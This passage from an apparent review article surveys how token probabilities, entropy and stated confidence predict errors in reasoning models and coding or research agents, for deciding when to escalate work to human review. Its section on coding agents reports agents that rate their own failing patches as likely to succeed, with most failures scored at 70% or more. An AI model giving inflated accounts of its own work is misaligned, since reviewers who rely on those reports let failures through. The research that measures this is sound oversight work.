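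Words such as "Wait" can help a reasoning model correct itself yet be too noisy a signal for escalation. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a model questioned its work without any visible error. GPT-5 judged the reasoning to be wrong in only 24.4% of these cases, averaged over four models. Yet when the researchers cut off failed chains partway and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15% of them went on to reach the right answer. False alarms matter more in escalation because each one takes up a reviewer's time, whereas a needless self-check uses a few hundred tokens.

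### Filtering chains by local confidence

Token confidence does help in one well-studied case. To improve accuracy, a system can sample many chains of reasoning for one problem and take a vote on the answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the model's token probabilities to decide which chains get to vote. Their confidence at position $i$ is

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j),$$

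where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. A model that is nearly certain of one token gives the others tiny probabilities, and their large negative logarithms raise the score. With two candidates, an even split gives 0.69, and a split of 0.98 to 0.02 gives 1.97.

An average over a whole chain can hide a short breakdown, so the method, known as DeepConf, averages over stretches of up to 2,048 tokens. A chain's score can be its lowest such average, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens. The table compares a plain vote among 512 chains with a weighted vote among the 10% that were most confident at the end:

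| Model and competition | Plain vote | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |

HMMT has 30 problems, so the largest gain is about four problems and the loss in the last row is about one. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to chains in which the model is confident but wrong. The method can also stop a chain as soon as its confidence drops below a threshold. Together with a separate rule that stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, this reduced generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

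Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, questions what the score measures. The study sampled 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested how well each score separated right chains from wrong ones for the same problem:

| Score (AUROC) | Competition problems | School problems |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
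| DeepConf's lowest average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| The same, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Longer chains were wrong more often, and they also tend to have a lower minimum confidence because they have more chances to reach a low point. This effect persists after averaging over 2,048 tokens because confidence drifts slowly instead of varying independently from token to token. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens within a chain, which keeps the values but removes the drift, most of the effect disappeared.

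Confidence fell sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens in both right and wrong reasoning chains. Wrong chains contained only slightly more of these words. Stopping chains early based on confidence worked no better than sampling fewer chains.

The audit used one small model and easier problems, and many of its chains were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so it doesn't refute the gains on hard competitions. But it does show that researchers should compare a confidence score with chain length before concluding that the score detects errors. Selecting chains is also easier than escalation, because all the chains answer the same, equally difficult problem, whereas a review queue has to rank different problems against each other.

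### Structured output

Configuration commands have a fixed syntax, so they leave little room for choice of wording, and every value matters. Changing "mac-limit 10" to "mac-limit 1" reduces the number of devices a network switch allows on a port from ten to one. Uncertainty about such a token is uncertainty about content, so the main objection to token entropy, that it also reflects uncertainty about wording, should be weaker here.

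Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn plain requests into commands for a Juniper switch. They separated keywords, which belong to the switch's fixed vocabulary, from parameters, which are values the user must supply. For example, the request "Create new user account with operator privilege" doesn't name the new user. If the model is uncertain about the name, the system can ask for it. Uncertainty about a keyword suggests the model may have misunderstood the task, and the user should rephrase the request.

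A word's entropy was defined as the highest entropy among its tokens. Across 198 requests of varying clarity, entropy on parameters rose with the number of missing values. The rank correlation was 0.43 to 0.54 in most settings and 0.85 when the prompt included a template of the command. Entropy on keywords rose with the vagueness of the description, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.54.

These correlations show that entropy reflects ambiguity in the request, but not that it detects wrong commands. Alsamarneh and Alhussein report only how each kind of entropy correlates with the kind of ambiguity it should match. If vague descriptions raise parameter entropy just as much, the system will often ask the wrong question.

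They chose which commands to withhold based on disagreement among up to 30 sampled commands, counting two as the same only if their text matched exactly. Accuracy tended to be lower when the samples disagreed more, with rank correlations between −0.25 and −0.59. However, the model was right only about 20% of the time without a template, and it often repeated the same wrong command. Agreement was therefore useful for ranking commands but not for approving them automatically.

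### What coding agents say about their own success

Stated confidence, the number a model writes when asked how likely it is to be right, is a different signal from token probability. A model can put nearly all its probability on "90%" or split it evenly between "90%" and "60%", but neither case shows the token probabilities of the work it is judging. Results for one signal therefore don't carry over to the other.

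*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on 100 software tasks. One agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and a second agent using the same model estimated the chance that the patch would work. The second agent could read the code but not run tests. It gave estimates before the first agent started and after it finished, and in another version it was prompted to look for bugs first.

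| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The ranking was also poor, which overconfidence alone need not cause, and seeing the finished patch did not improve it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the estimating agent's confidence. But with only 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC columns are within the margin of error.

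In the ordinary review, 72% of the estimates for failing patches were at least 70%, so a fixed threshold of 70% would have let most failures through. The instruction to look for bugs reduced this share to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so it did not help distinguish them.

A 2026 experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, covering 2,004 decisions, also found that low stated confidence was a meaningful reason for review on structured question answering but had little value on software engineering tasks. Because the experiment used only two models and four benchmarks, this contrast is more reliable than the exact figures.

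### Token probabilities and agent actions

Tests of token-level scores on agent actions do exist, and the results are moderate. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, predicted whether a coding agent's next tool call would run without an error. On one set of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified, the AUROCs were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.57 |
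| Mean log-probability, whole run | 0.65 |
| Mean log-probability, latest block | 0.68 |
| Classifier trained on a small model's probabilities | 0.77 |
| Classifier trained on the agent's own probabilities | 0.82 |

The untrained token scores gave results close to those Piatrashyn and colleagues found for their agent's actions. But a command can run without an error and still do the wrong thing, so these figures don't show how well the scores detect bad decisions.

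The method in the fourth row of the table suits agents whose providers withhold token probabilities. A 4-billion-parameter model reads the agent's output and computes the probability that it would have produced each token itself. This model's entropy was higher on failing steps than on successful ones during the reasoning, but lower during the action. Averaging over both parts therefore cancels some of the evidence, and keeping them separate raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06.

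Grotov and Malykh then used the small model's score to block doubtful actions and make the agent plan again. Failed tool calls fell from 21% to 15% of the total, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens, but it solved 44% of the tasks instead of 49%. These are single runs, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that preventing failed commands helped the agent solve tasks. Blocking a command also removes any error message the agent could have learned from.

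The relation between entropy and failure can also reverse when the software around the model changes. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model in several harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Many wrong runs were long and had low entropy when the model ran without a harness or in one called OpenCode, but in another, ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones. A threshold chosen for one harness could therefore flag mainly successful runs in another. *TRACER* (2026) notes that token confidence can stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses a tool, so it adds direct measures of repetition and of mismatches between actions and their results.

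### From single steps to whole tasks

Even a reliable score for each step doesn't give the chance that the whole task will succeed. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and the task needs all ten. If errors are independent, the task succeeds about 60% of the time. If they always occur together, it succeeds 95% of the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make this point formally and find that errors in real runs depend on each other. In their experiments with four models, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

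Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested when uncertainty begins to predict the outcome. Their agents answered hard research questions by searching the web, in runs of up to 80 tool calls. They tried several ways of combining each score across steps, and the table uses the one that most often worked best. The AUROCs at the end of the run, averaged over five open models, were:

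| Score | BrowseComp | BrowseComp in Chinese | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, last step | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Highest mean entropy of any step | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity, last step | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Stated confidence clearly beat the token scores here, the reverse of the result for individual tool calls. It also did far better than in the patch experiment. One likely reason is that a research agent can check whether a page it finds fits every part of the question, while the agents that judged patches could not run the code. Semantic entropy was competitive, and beat stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam for both models tested, but it required eight complete runs instead of one.

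Halfway through a run, no score exceeded an average AUROC of 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agents' frequent changes of direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one change, with an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is weak evidence about whether the final answer is correct. Confidence became more closely related to correctness only after the last change of direction.

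For these tasks, letting the agent finish and restarting the run if its confidence was low worked better than interrupting it partway. Searching the web rarely changes anything, so waiting takes only time and compute. But an agent that deletes files or sends messages may do damage before it finishes. In a test with command-line tasks, where earlier actions constrain later ones, stated confidence was more informative at the halfway point, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.
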